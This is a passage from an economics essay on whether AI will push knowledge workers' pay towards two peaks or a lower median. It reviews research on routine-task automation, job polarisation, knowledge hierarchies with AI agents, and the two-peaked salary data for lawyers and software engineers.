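For programming, the answer may depend on seniority. In their essay on AI, Autor and Thompson argue that AI relieves senior engineers of relatively inexpert work, such as boilerplate code and routine debugging, so they can concentrate on design and difficult problems, and their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing working code is the expert part of the job. As AI takes it over, Autor and Thompson expect entry-level wages to fall, while employment may grow as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. Having more programmers and a lower median wage would come close to the claim.

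Pay data give some support to the idea that senior workers keep the valuable work. Richardson and Wang's *Unbundling jobs* finds that in information technology jobs, design and evaluation are associated with higher pay, and maintenance and monitoring with lower pay. It also finds that employers value some tasks less than they did before 2022. The sample is a selected set of jobs, and the timing alone doesn't show that AI is the cause. AI agents may also become able to do design work, since the length of the software tasks they can complete is growing quickly.

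People disagree about which legal tasks matter. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) describes AI as helping lawyers with basic duties such as summarising documents, leaving them with the harder ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that AI can also let paralegals produce parts of documents that once required a lawyer. The first change makes a lawyer's job require more expertise, and the second exposes it to competition.

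Employment can rise while the median wage falls within the same firm. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, contrasts first-year associates, who draft memos, with partners, who manage clients and develop strategy. Similarly, junior analysts clean data and build models, while senior analysts interpret the results. The juniors' tasks are generally more exposed to AI. But if AI does all of a junior analyst's work, the firm may not need one at any wage.

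PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* estimates that AI could make about half of the world's advertised jobs less expert, including systems administration, and about a quarter more expert. These are a consultancy's estimates, and they don't show that people have moved into those jobs.

Hosseini and Lichtinger have also tried to estimate how AI affects both the demand for workers and the supply of them. They had language models rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without AI's help. They estimate that the pool of qualified workers grows most in fairly expert occupations and much less at the very top, where few people come close to qualifying even with AI's help. Productivity gains, however, keep increasing with expertise. Wages therefore rise sharply at the top, while occupations in the upper middle lose part of the wage premium that came from the scarcity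 of qualified workers. Overall, wage inequality between occupations rises. Hosseini and Lichtinger concede that the ratings are hard to check.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about inequality, because in its model simplifying tasks helps less skilled workers most. With moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile wages to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law is among the college subjects that lose value. The occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative wages fall the most, which is the pattern the third link requires.

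Whether a fall in an occupation's relative wage means an actual pay cut depends on how much average wages rise. If they rose by 28 per cent, an occupation whose wage fell by 10 per cent relative to the average would still pay about 15 per cent more than before. But when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost to workers of adopting AI, which is highest for the less skilled, the average gain shrinks to 0.3 per cent. The same relative fall would then mean a pay cut of nearly 10 per cent.

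AI may also affect people in the same occupation differently. In the model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026), the tasks that AI doesn't take over become a larger part of the job, so a programmer who is good with clients could gain from the same tool that hurts one who is only good at writing code.

Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, before generative AI. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey have since tested the idea on job advertisements in 39 countries. They found that wages rise when AI automates the less skilled parts of a job, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that advertised wages did not rise where AI lowers the expertise required, but that is weaker than finding that they fell. Postings in highly exposed occupations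 also fell by 6.1 per cent on average. So far, these results fit the experience of accounting clerks better than that of inventory clerks.

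## What did earlier computerisation do to the wages of skilled workers?

Between about 1970 and 2000, computers mostly helped skilled workers. Computers took over work that clerks and factory workers used to do, and demand for graduates grew. After 2000, demand for skilled work seems to have weakened, at least in North America. For both periods, economists have found it easier to explain which jobs grew than how pay changed.

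### Routine and nonroutine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Fitting a windscreen on an assembly line is routine, and so is much of bookkeeping. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the steps well enough to program them. Routine tasks can therefore take training, while some nonroutine ones, such as reading handwriting on a cheque, are easy for most adults.

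In their model, all production needs both kinds of task, and computers can do only the routine kind:

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × H^b

No employer will pay a person more for a routine task than a computer costs, so routine pay falls in step with the price of computers. Cheaper routine work also makes nonroutine workers more productive. For example, a better search of past cases improves a lawyer's research. In a simple model where half of income goes to nonroutine work, halving the price of computers halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work. People who can do both kinds of work then switch to the nonroutine kind.

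Real wages for routine work haven't followed the price of computing, which has fallen more than a trillionfold. Autor and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that computers are perfect substitutes for routine workers. Their argument depends only on computers replacing routine work more easily than nonroutine work.

To test it, they combined the American government's ratings of the tasks in about 450 occupations with data on how many people worked in each. They scored each kind of task on a percentile scale where the 1960 average is 50.

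| Kind of task | What the rating measures | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing and planning activities | Up 11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | Up 6.8 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits and standards | Down 8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Down 4.3 |

Tasks changed most in industries that computerised quickly. Industries that had relied more on routine work in 1960 later tended to adopt more computers, although that earlier reliance explains only about a tenth of the variation in their computer use. Autor and colleagues calculate that the change in tasks can account for 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect comes from people with the same job title coming to do different tasks.

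Skilled workers did well in this account because few computer programs in 2003 could solve new problems or make a persuasive argument. Generative AI can do both, without anyone first writing down the rules. Past computerisation is therefore a better guide to what happens to workers when machines take over their tasks than to which workers will be affected.

### More jobs at the top and bottom

If computers take over routine tasks, the effect on the mix of jobs depends on who was doing those tasks. *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (Goos and Manning, 2004) found that in America it was mostly people in the middle of the pay scale. In the middle third, 63 per cent of workers had jobs with more routine cognitive work than average, a higher proportion than in the top or bottom third. The best-paid third did mostly nonroutine mental work, and the lowest-paid third did the most nonroutine manual work, such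 as filling shelves. Goos and Manning therefore expected employment to shift from the middle of the pay scale towards both ends, which they named job polarisation.

"Lousy and Lovely Jobs" found that between 1975 and 1999 employment in Britain grew strongly in the best-paid fifth of jobs, ranked by median wage, grew less in the worst-paid tenth and shrank in between. It also estimated that the changing mix of jobs between 1976 and 1995 would have raised employment by 35 to 45 per cent near the top of the pay scale and by 8 to 20 per cent near the bottom, and reduced it across most of the middle. Care assistants and specialists in finance were among the fastest-growing occupations, while clerical and skilled factory jobs declined.

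David Autor and David Dorn reported a similar pattern in America in a 2013 paper, *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, which compared local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted more information technology, and their less educated workers moved into services such as cleaning, catering and care. Pay in these places grew fastest at the top and bottom. Nationally, the share of working hours in service occupations rose by about 30 per cent.

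That rise was modest in absolute terms, because these occupations started from a small base. *Don't Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, 2013) puts the increase in their share of employment at 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007, when it was still below 13 per cent. The share of all low-paid occupations in American employment fell from 21.1 to 20.0 per cent over the same period. Most of the share lost by middle-paid occupations went to better-paid ones.

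### Why wages did not follow jobs

In Britain, pay in the lowest-paid jobs fell further behind pay in the middle. The gap should have narrowed if demand was falling for jobs in the middle and rising for those at the bottom. Goos and Manning found that median wages tended to grow faster in jobs that paid more at the start, and they acknowledged that this is a problem for the routine-task account. They concluded that the growing number of women in the workforce could not explain the pattern.

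The changing mix of jobs still widened pay gaps. On its own, it accounts for 54 per cent of the growth in the gap between high and middle earners in Britain from 1976 to 1995, and 33 per cent of the growth in the gap between middle and low earners. When Goos and Manning add the changes in each job's median wage, the figures rise to 79 and 51 per cent.

Canada had a similar experience. Green and Sand (2013), in *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?*, found that employment had grown faster in high-paid and low-paid occupations than in the middle since 1981. Until 2005, however, wages grew fastest in high-paid occupations and slowest in low-paid ones. Some wage polarisation appeared later, but only in parts of the country. Wages polarised in America in the 1990s, but Green and Sand describe this as an exception among countries.

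The American evidence also has problems. Mishel and colleagues point out that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, both in decades when wage inequality rose and in decades when it fell. The employment share of the lowest-paid occupations grew in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s, but wages at the bottom rose relative to the middle only in the 1990s. Service occupations fit the theory especially badly. Nearly all their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. Mishel and colleagues object to using the changes in employment to explain wages, but take no position on whether computers caused those changes.

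Autor has since accepted part of the criticism, according to *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that published Mishel's work. In a paper for the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, he found no job polarisation in America in the 2000s. He also found that job polarisation need not lead to wage polarisation.

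One reason is that displaced workers need other jobs. If a clerk who loses routine work becomes a care assistant, the supply of care assistants grows along with demand for them. Employment in care work then rises, but pay can rise or fall. *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (Autor, 2024) lists this crowding of workers into less expert jobs among the ways technology can harm them. Crowding has the same effect on pay as the influx of newcomers described in the previous section, although here the technology hasn't made the job easier. Programmers' wages could fall if AI displaced people from other knowledge work and enough of them moved into programming.

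Defenders also argue that average wages don't show how the price of routine work changed, because the average rises if the least productive clerks leave first. In *The Price of Polarization* (2020), Michael Böhm tried to correct for this by comparing two generations of American men at about the same age, one in the late 1980s and the other in the late 2000s. He used their measured talents to predict what kind of work each man would do. He found that pay for a given amount of skill rose faster in analytical and manual work than in routine work, as the theory predicts. Under the expertise explanation, wages in different routine jobs can also move in different directions, depending on whether computers take over the easy tasks or the hard ones.

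These replies make the theory more plausible but less useful for forecasting wages. A forecast of an occupation's pay has to account for who leaves the occupation, who enters it and what other work the newcomers could do, as well as for computers taking over its routine tasks.

### How much of American wage inequality comes from automation?

Losses are hard to measure by occupation, because people who lose their jobs often leave the occupation too. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo instead compared 500 groups of workers, defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity and whether they were born in America.

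Autor's lecture slides set out the kind of model that lies behind this work. Producing anything takes a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and the wage is:

w = s × Y/L

Here s is the share of tasks that people do, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. In this model s is also the labour share, the part of total income that workers receive. Automation lowers s, which reduces the wage, but it also raises output per worker, which increases the wage. Whether the wage rises or falls overall depends on how much cheaper the machines are.

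Suppose people do 60 per cent of tasks and machines take over another 3 percentage points, so s falls by 5 per cent. If machines cost 20 per cent less than people for those tasks, output rises by about 0.7 per cent and the wage falls by about 4 per cent. If they cost 90 per cent less, output rises by about 7 per cent and the wage rises by about 2 per cent. Mediocre automation is therefore worse for workers than very good automation, as AI Frontiers also argued. New tasks that only people can do raise s again. Autor notes that over the past four decades such tasks have tended to require more skill, which helps educated workers most.

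Automation can reduce wages much more for groups that do many of the automated tasks than for others, because everyone shares in the extra output but only some people lose work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much work automation had taken over in each industry between 1980 and 2016, partly from the fall in the industry's labour share. They then divided each industry's lost work among groups of workers according to how much routine work each group had been doing in that industry.

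Highly educated workers lost few tasks to automation. The groups that lost the most work to it also had the weakest wage growth, and this relationship accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in pay differences between groups since 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced the real wages of men without a high school diploma by 8.8 per cent, and of women without one by 2.3 per cent.

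The labour share can fall for reasons other than automation, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this and concluded that neither market power nor the decline of trade unions played a major part in the growth of inequality. Mishel and colleagues think wage inequality can be explained without an important role for technology, so how much automation contributed remains in dispute.

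The 2022 estimate makes the third link of the chain more credible for knowledge workers, because it suggests that automation can cut a group's real wages over decades in which the economy grows richer. But the estimate covers people who lost work, so it provides little evidence about an occupation that expands at the same time.

### Skilled work after 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (2016) that American demand for skilled mental work began to decline around 2000, while the number of graduates kept growing. In their explanation, firms needed many skilled people to build and install new computer systems, but fewer to maintain them. If AI leads companies to commission a lot of new software, some of the extra programming jobs could be temporary for the same reason.

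Beaudry and his co-authors found that graduates responded by moving down into jobs that less educated people used to do, pushing some of those people into worse jobs or out of work. Goos and Manning report hints of something similar in earlier British surveys. Between 1986 and 2001, employers in every broad occupation raised the qualifications they asked for, and more workers said they didn't need those qualifications to do the job.

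Other evidence fits a slowdown. Mishel and colleagues found that the best-paid American occupations stopped gaining employment share in the 2000s, and Green and Sand found that job polarisation in Canada flattened after 2000. Lu (2019), in *Technology and Employment*, attributes this to computers becoming able to do some of the tasks in highly skilled jobs while still helping with others. If Lu is right, skilled workers were losing some of their protection before generative AI arrived, but Beaudry and his co-authors attribute the slowdown to the end of an investment boom. The 2000s also included the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

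Programmers' and engineers' skills also go out of date quickly. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast the skills employers wanted were changing in each occupation. Graduates in computer science and engineering start on much higher pay than most other graduates, but more than half of that advantage disappears in their first decade of work, though their own pay can keep rising. Deming and Noray argue that experience is worth less in fast-changing occupations because workers' existing skills become obsolete as they learn new ones on the job.

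Deming and Noray also found that technical graduates tend to leave fast-changing occupations as they gain experience. A programmer who becomes a manager is no longer counted in the median pay for programmers, even if the move came with a large pay rise. If AI makes skills go out of date faster, and more programmers leave for better-paid work as they gain experience, that median could fall partly because the high earners have changed job title.

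### Differences within an occupation

Most of this research compares different occupations or groups of workers, whereas the claim is about pay splitting among people who do the same kind of work. Pay within an occupation can split in two while its median stays the same, and clerks can fall behind lawyers without any split among the lawyers.

Studies disagree about how much of the growth in pay inequality happened within occupations. Mishel and colleagues attribute a large and growing share of the American increase to pay differences between people in the same detailed occupation. Goos and Manning found that in Britain, pay differences between workers of the same age and sex in the same occupation and industry explained only about a third of the increase. These results are closer than they look, because the British calculation attributes some of the growth in inequality within occupations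 to age or industry. This would happen if pay rose faster for older lawyers than for younger ones, or for accountants at banks than for those at charities.

Even the American result is compatible with a single peak, because Mishel and colleagues measure inequality by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An occupation where half the people earn $80,000 and half earn $120,000 has the same variance as one where pay follows a bell curve with a mean of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000.

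## What would make pay form two peaks and not merely spread out?

Even when an occupation contains two groups with different average pay, its pay distribution may have only one peak. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) give a test for two equally large groups whose values follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The combined distribution has two peaks only if the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards further out. When the averages are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a dip. If the averages are closer, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint and the sum has a single peak.

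Height fails the test, although it is the standard textbook example of two peaks. American men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75 inches.

The smaller a group is, the further its average must be from the other group's to form a separate peak, because the larger group's tail can hide it. The averages must be at least 2.7 standard deviations apart when the smaller group is 30 per cent of the total, and about 3.3 when it is 10 per cent.

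Suppose that 90 per cent of the workers in an occupation earn an average of $130,000 and the other 10 per cent an average of $300,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000 in each group. Pay would then have a clear second peak. In a survey of 10,000 workers, about 110 would earn within $10,000 of $242,000, the lowest point between the peaks, and about 200 would earn within $10,000 of $300,000.

If the standard deviation of the high-paid group is $100,000 instead, the second peak flattens into a shoulder. About 80 people would earn between $270,000 and $290,000, and about 80 between $290,000 and $310,000. A dip of 0.3 per cent remains, but it is too small for any survey to detect. Stock grants could flatten the peak in this way, since colleagues who joined a company at different times may hold grants of very different value.

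The choice of chart can also affect whether a second peak appears. Economists often plot pay on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage differences. This squeezes high salaries together and turns the shoulder into a second peak about 17 per cent higher than the dip. Rounding can create false peaks too. Schilling and colleagues describe a class in which suspiciously many men gave their height as exactly six feet, and salaries may similarly bunch at round numbers.

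### Superstars and strong teams

Many theories of high pay start from differences in skill and work out what each extra bit of skill is worth. The shape of pay then follows from a short formula:

f(w) = g(z) / w′(z)

Here f(w) is the number of people at each level of pay, g(z) is the number at each level of skill, and w′(z) is the extra pay from a little more skill. Suppose that skill has one peak and that each further step in skill adds at least as much pay as the step before. Above the most common level of skill, each step then has fewer people, spread over a range of pay at least as wide, so the number of people at each level of pay falls steadily and no second peak can form. For an upper peak to form, pay has to jump at some level of skill, or climb steeply and then level off, or skill itself has to come in two clusters.

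Sherwin Rosen's 1981 theory of superstars predicts a long tail of high pay. Rosen observed that the best performers earn far more than the second best, even though most consumers can barely tell them apart, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* recounts. The theory requires that customers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and that technology let one performer serve a large market at little extra cost. Both conditions often hold for software. In his lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) connects this to indivisibility, because a company can't combine several ordinary chief executives into one excellent one, so pay need not be proportional to skill. But the second best still earn more than the third best, and so on down, and nothing in the theory makes people bunch at a high level of pay.

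Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, assumes that a product takes many steps and that a mistake in any one of them ruins it. If ten workers each do one step and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of the products work. If each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent do. A team that is 4 per cent more reliable at each step therefore produces about 50 per cent more, and its members can earn 50 per cent more.

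A careless worker also does more damage in a strong team than in a weak one, so the most reliable workers end up together. This sorting widens pay gaps between firms, but workers of middling reliability still form firms of their own and earn middling pay, so the middle doesn't empty.

### Experts and the people who ask them

Both theories leave out how knowledge workers rely on each other. In a law firm or a software team, junior people handle what they can and pass the hard problems up. Luis Garicano introduced a model of such knowledge hierarchies in 2000. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that organising work this way makes pay more unequal than if everyone worked alone.

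In a two-layer version, a worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes an expert h units of time, where a whole task takes one unit. One expert can therefore support this many workers:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If h is 0.5 and the workers can solve 80 per cent of problems themselves, an expert can support ten of them. An expert who learns to solve one more problem in a hundred raises the output of all ten. A worker who learns the same thing adds less, because the expert might have solved that problem anyway. So the same gain in knowledge is worth more near the top than near the bottom.

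Better communication strengthens this effect. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, argue that email and similar tools let experts help more people, so experts earn a lot more. Pay among the least knowledgeable becomes more equal, because their knowledge was useful mainly for saving experts' time. The most knowledgeable workers below the experts lose out, because top experts no longer need to work only with them and can lead large teams of people who know little. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this the "shadow of superstars" and propose it as an explanation for American wage polarisation since the late 1980s, although economists dispute how long wages at the bottom were catching up. The theory can explain why people in the middle lose ground, but it still predicts a smooth range of pay from bottom to top.

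### What happens when AI joins the hierarchy

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI agents to this model. All the agents have the same knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. In one version, an agent can do everything a person with the same knowledge can, including working alone. In the other, it can only answer people's questions.

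The table shows what the paper's equations imply for one of its examples, in which knowledge is spread evenly across people and h is 0.5. Basic AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems and advanced AI 85 per cent. Pay is in units of output, and each solved problem yields one unit.

| Kind of AI | Lowest pay | Median pay | Highest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.58 |
| Basic, works alone | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
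| Advanced, works alone | 0.43 | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| Basic, only assists | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, only assists | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic AI that works alone comes closest to the claim about knowledge workers. It competes with the less knowledgeable for routine work, and the best experts switch from helping people to supervising AI, so the remaining workers have to rely on weaker experts. Median pay falls by about 20 per cent and the highest pay rises by 27 per cent. Ide and Talamàs also prove that total labour income rises, so average pay rises despite the lower median.

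Advanced AI that works alone helps both the most and the least knowledgeable people, the latter because they can now get good advice cheaply. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's earn less. Someone who can solve 85 per cent of problems earned about 1.00 before and now earns 0.85, the same amount an AI agent produces alone.

Pay does not split in two in either case. Ide and Talamàs prove that when AI works alone, pay rises continuously with knowledge, and each further step in knowledge raises pay by at least as much as the last. Under the formula for the shape of pay, this produces a longer tail unless knowledge itself has two clusters. Those clusters could form if AI stopped juniors from learning on the job and left few people between beginners and experts, but the model holds everyone's knowledge fixed.

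AI that only assists people can make pay bunch at the bottom. When that AI is advanced, about 73 per cent of people ask it for help, and they all earn exactly 0.85 because it is free to use and brings them up to the same level. The best-paid person earns only 46 per cent more than they do. This is the rival prediction that pay compresses.

Ide and Talamàs expect real AI to fall between the two versions. Coding agents that finish long tasks by themselves move programming towards the version in which AI works alone, while the work of a lawyer who has to appear in court is closer to the version in which it cannot.

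These results depend on computing power being plentiful compared with people's time, on help taking fairly little time to give, and on AI knowing less than the best humans. If AI matched the best humans, they would lose too. The model also assumes there is always more work to do. If computing power outstripped the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI would become unemployed. Because the model keeps the price of output fixed, it shows how the median can fall without any drop in the price of knowledge work, but not what a drop would add.

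### Mistakes and coordination

AI also makes confident mistakes that somebody has to catch. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) add this to a model of a knowledge hierarchy and find that the effect on junior jobs depends on where a firm uses AI. If AI does the juniors' tasks, the firm hires fewer juniors but wants them to know more, so that they can check the AI's work. If AI extends what juniors can do, or if it takes over the experts' advice or speeds it up, the firm can hire juniors who know less.

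Only the second group of uses points towards a large number of low-paid workers. Xu and colleagues find that the number of juniors per expert first falls and later rises as AI improves, so the high-paid share of the workforce could grow for a while before it shrinks. But they study whom firms hire, and pay would also depend on how many people could do the new junior jobs.

*Organizing Intelligence* separates skill at tasks from skill at coordinating other people. Its example has 12 specialists, who either code or write, and two coordinators, who are poor at both but help a team work together. In units where running one copy of the AI costs 1, the specialists earn 4.15 and the coordinators 2.41. AI that matches the average person lowers their pay to 2.90 and 1.30, although all 14 people keep their jobs.

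If AI then surpasses everyone at coding and writing but coordinates no better than before, the specialists earn 0.39 and the coordinators 0.48, which reverses the order of their pay. The numbers are illustrative, but a group's high pay evidently depends on a skill that AI lacks, and AI can later gain that skill. Both groups also earn far less than they did at the start, which is closer to the prediction that all pay falls than to a split.

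### Workers whom AI replaces and workers who build it

A model that sorts people into separate types produces two peaks more easily. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) uses the three groups described at the start: replaceable workers such as routine coders, complementary workers such as machine learning engineers, and a third type that includes doctors and managers. The complementary workers help build AI and can also work elsewhere in the economy.

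The pay of replaceable workers falls with the price of AI. Employers outside the AI industry have to compete with it for complementary workers, whose pay therefore rises. While AI is taking over the replaceable work, the ratio of complementary to replaceable pay is:

(A × Φ)^(1/c)

A is the productivity of AI, c is the complementary workers' share in producing it, and Φ is a constant that depends on c. If only complementary workers build AI, the ratio is A.

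Suppose there are equal numbers of the three types of worker, and all earn $100,000 when firms first find AI worth using. Once AI is three times as productive, replaceable workers earn about $55,000, the third type about $110,000 and complementary workers about $165,000. If pay within each type has a standard deviation of $30,000, the replaceable and complementary workers on their own would form two clear peaks. Adding the third type fills the dip between them and leaves a single peak in the middle. Jackson and Kanik drop the third type when they analyse taxes, to keep the model simple. That version has only two levels of pay because it has only two types of worker.

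The median worker in this example belongs to the third type and gains 10 per cent. The median would fall and two peaks would remain only if replaceable workers made up more than half of the workforce and the third type were small. That is more plausible within programming than across all knowledge work.

Retraining doesn't close the gap in this model. If replaceable workers become machine learning engineers, more people build AI, which lowers its price and the pay of the remaining replaceable workers. The ratio between the two wages stays the same, though more people earn the higher one. This holds only while AI is taking over the replaceable work. If replaceable workers also help to produce AI, that phase eventually ends and their pay rises with the economy again.

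The result also assumes that AI producers compete. A monopolist would charge more for AI, so firms would replace fewer people with it and hire fewer workers who complement it. That would narrow the pay gap and make the split less sharp, though the monopolist's owners would profit.

### Two classes of employer

In Jackson and Kanik's model, competition makes complementary workers earn the same at an AI company as anywhere else. In Ide and Talamàs's model, it also makes people with the same knowledge earn the same at every firm. In such models, the upper peak can be at a few large technology firms only if those firms employ most of the skilled people. The peak could also form there through a firm pay premium, the extra pay a worker gets for being at a particular employer. For example, a very profitable firm might pay a premium to keep its staff from leaving.

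Pay premiums at top firms can separate equally skilled people into two peaks, but only if the premiums are large. In the occupation where 90 per cent of workers average $130,000, suppose that the other 10 per cent work at top firms and that pay has a standard deviation of $40,000 in both groups. A second peak then appears only if the averages differ by at least about $133,000, so a premium of $100,000 is too small. If the top firms also attract people who would have earned $50,000 more than the others anyway, the difference grows to $150,000, and sorting and the premium together produce a second peak that neither would produce alone.

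That calculation assumes only two kinds of employer. If other firms paid premiums of $25,000, $50,000 and $75,000, their staff would fill the dip between the peaks. For two peaks to form, employers have to fall into distinct classes, as they do in American law, where many large firms pay first-year lawyers the same salary.

AI could create such classes if a few firms kept the best models for themselves. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI on equal terms. They cite a survey of around 100 Fortune 500 companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which 94 per cent used existing general-purpose models and only 6 per cent were building specialised ones. That makes equal access plausible for ordinary companies, but it doesn't show whether AI developers rent out their best models.

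## Is pay in law and software already bimodal?

American lawyers' starting pay has had two clear peaks since 2000, more than twenty years before ChatGPT came out. Official wage statistics for software developers fit a single peak, but job offers that engineers have reported to a pay-comparison website form two.

### How starting pay in law split

The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), an American association of legal careers advisers, collects data on the salaries of each graduating law class. In 1991, according to NALP's *Salaries for New Lawyers* (2008), about 40 per cent of salaries were between $30,000 and $40,000. Big firms typically paid $70,000, but only 6 per cent of salaries were at that level, so the distribution had one peak and a long tail. Large firms raised their pay during the 1990s without changing this shape. In 2000 many of them moved to $125,000 at once, and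 nearly 14 per cent of salaries were exactly that amount.

The table follows the two groups since then, using NALP's *Salaries for New Lawyers* (2012) and *Salary Distribution Curves*. The newest results are from Gray and Taylor (2026) in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*.

| Graduating class | Lower group | Share of salaries | Large-firm salary | Share of salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
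| 1991 | $30,000–40,000 | 40% | $70,000 | 6% |
| 2000 | $30,000–50,000 | 48% | $125,000 | 14% |
| 2009 | $40,000–65,000 | 32% | $160,000 | 25% |
| 2011 | $40,000–65,000 | 52% | $160,000 | 14% |
| 2022 | $50,000–90,000 | 52.5% | $205,000 or $215,000 | 22.5% |
| 2025 | $60,000–100,000 | 50% | $225,000 | 21.5% |

The range for the lower group widens over time, so its shares are only roughly comparable across years. There is still a gap between the groups, as few graduates in the class of 2025 earned close to the average salary of $128,412.

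Luu remarks that automation has hit lawyers hard, but automation is unlikely to have produced a second peak in a single year. NALP instead cites the number of firms that adopted the new salary. Large firms were also hiring a growing share of graduates, but that explains only part of the jump.

The curve exaggerates the upper peak because most graduates at large firms have their salaries recorded, compared with only about half of those at small firms. But uneven reporting can't have created the peak. Gray and Taylor have salaries for 71.6 per cent of full-time jobs lasting at least a year, and even if nobody whose salary is missing earned $225,000, about 15 per cent of all graduates in such jobs would still have earned exactly that. LawHub's *Job outcomes and salaries* adds that the curve leaves out graduates without full-time, long-term work, who made up about 10 per cent of the class of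 2024.

NALP's curve also covers only first jobs. Some associates later become partners and others move to smaller firms or to companies, so the distribution of pay across all lawyers could have a different shape.

### Why large firms pay the same salary

Above the Law (2014) traces the split to Gunderson Dettmer, a Silicon Valley law firm that raised its starting salary from $100,000 to $125,000 in 1999 to claim a place among the top firms. According to Luu, competitive law firms pay all their first-year lawyers the same salary, matching whichever firm seems to pay most. When the New York firm Cravath announced a starting salary of $180,000 in 2016, many others followed. A firm that refuses to match may lose the graduates it wants, and students may no longer consider it a top firm.

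Because pay hardly varies within this group, a fairly small number of lawyers can form a sharp peak. The peak can also grow much faster than large firms' share of jobs. Between the classes of 2007 and 2009, the share of jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers rose from 12.8 to 14.3 per cent, while the share of salaries at $160,000 rose from 16 to 25 per cent. NALP attributes part of that growth to more firms adopting the same salary.

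Firms match each other's raises more slowly when they have less need to compete. Several raised starting pay to $225,000 in late 2023 and 2024, according to NALP (2025). National Jurist's *Median first-year associate salary reaches $200,000 in January, says NALP* reports that the median at firms with more than 700 lawyers was still $215,000 in January 2025. Nikia Gray, NALP's director, explained that the market had softened and firms felt less pressure. In the class of 2023, 13.5 per cent of salaries were at $215,000 and 9.5 per cent at $225,000, but the rest of the firms eventually caught up, and the class of 2025 has a single upper peak at $225,000.

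Two peaks also make the median sensitive to small shifts in hiring from one peak to the other, because it lies between them, where salaries are sparse. The median starting salary at law firms fell from $160,000 for the class of 2024 to $155,000 for the class of 2025, even though salaries rose or held steady in every size of firm but one. Gray and Taylor attribute this partly to a drop in the largest firms' share of jobs, from 34.2 to 33.2 per cent.

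### Two peaks or three tiers in software?

Luu asked in 2016 whether programmers' pay was becoming bimodal, like lawyers'. The best data available came from about 100 offers to new graduates, which Dan Zhang and Jesse Collins had gathered in 2015 from members of a Facebook group called Hackathon Hackers. Total compensation ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. A chart of the offers technically had two peaks, but without the wide gap found in law.

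The group was also unusually well paid, with new graduates earning far more than the average for American programmers of all ages. Luu thought a representative sample might add a lower peak at $40,000 to $60,000, or might fill in the range and produce a smooth decline. Luu guessed that pay was spreading out without splitting into two peaks.

Technology companies do respond to each other's pay. In Luu's account, Facebook stayed out of an agreement that had held down pay at Google, Apple and other companies, and when it ended, those companies had to come close to Facebook's offers or lose staff. This brings pay at the best-paying companies closer together, but they still set each offer individually, so it doesn't put thousands of people on the same salary.

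Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager at Uber in Amsterdam, argued in 2021 that developers' pay has three tiers. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Trimodal Nature of Software Engineering Salaries in the Netherlands and Europe*, he sorts employers by the market they compete in:

| Employers compare their pay with | Examples | Senior engineer's total pay (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|
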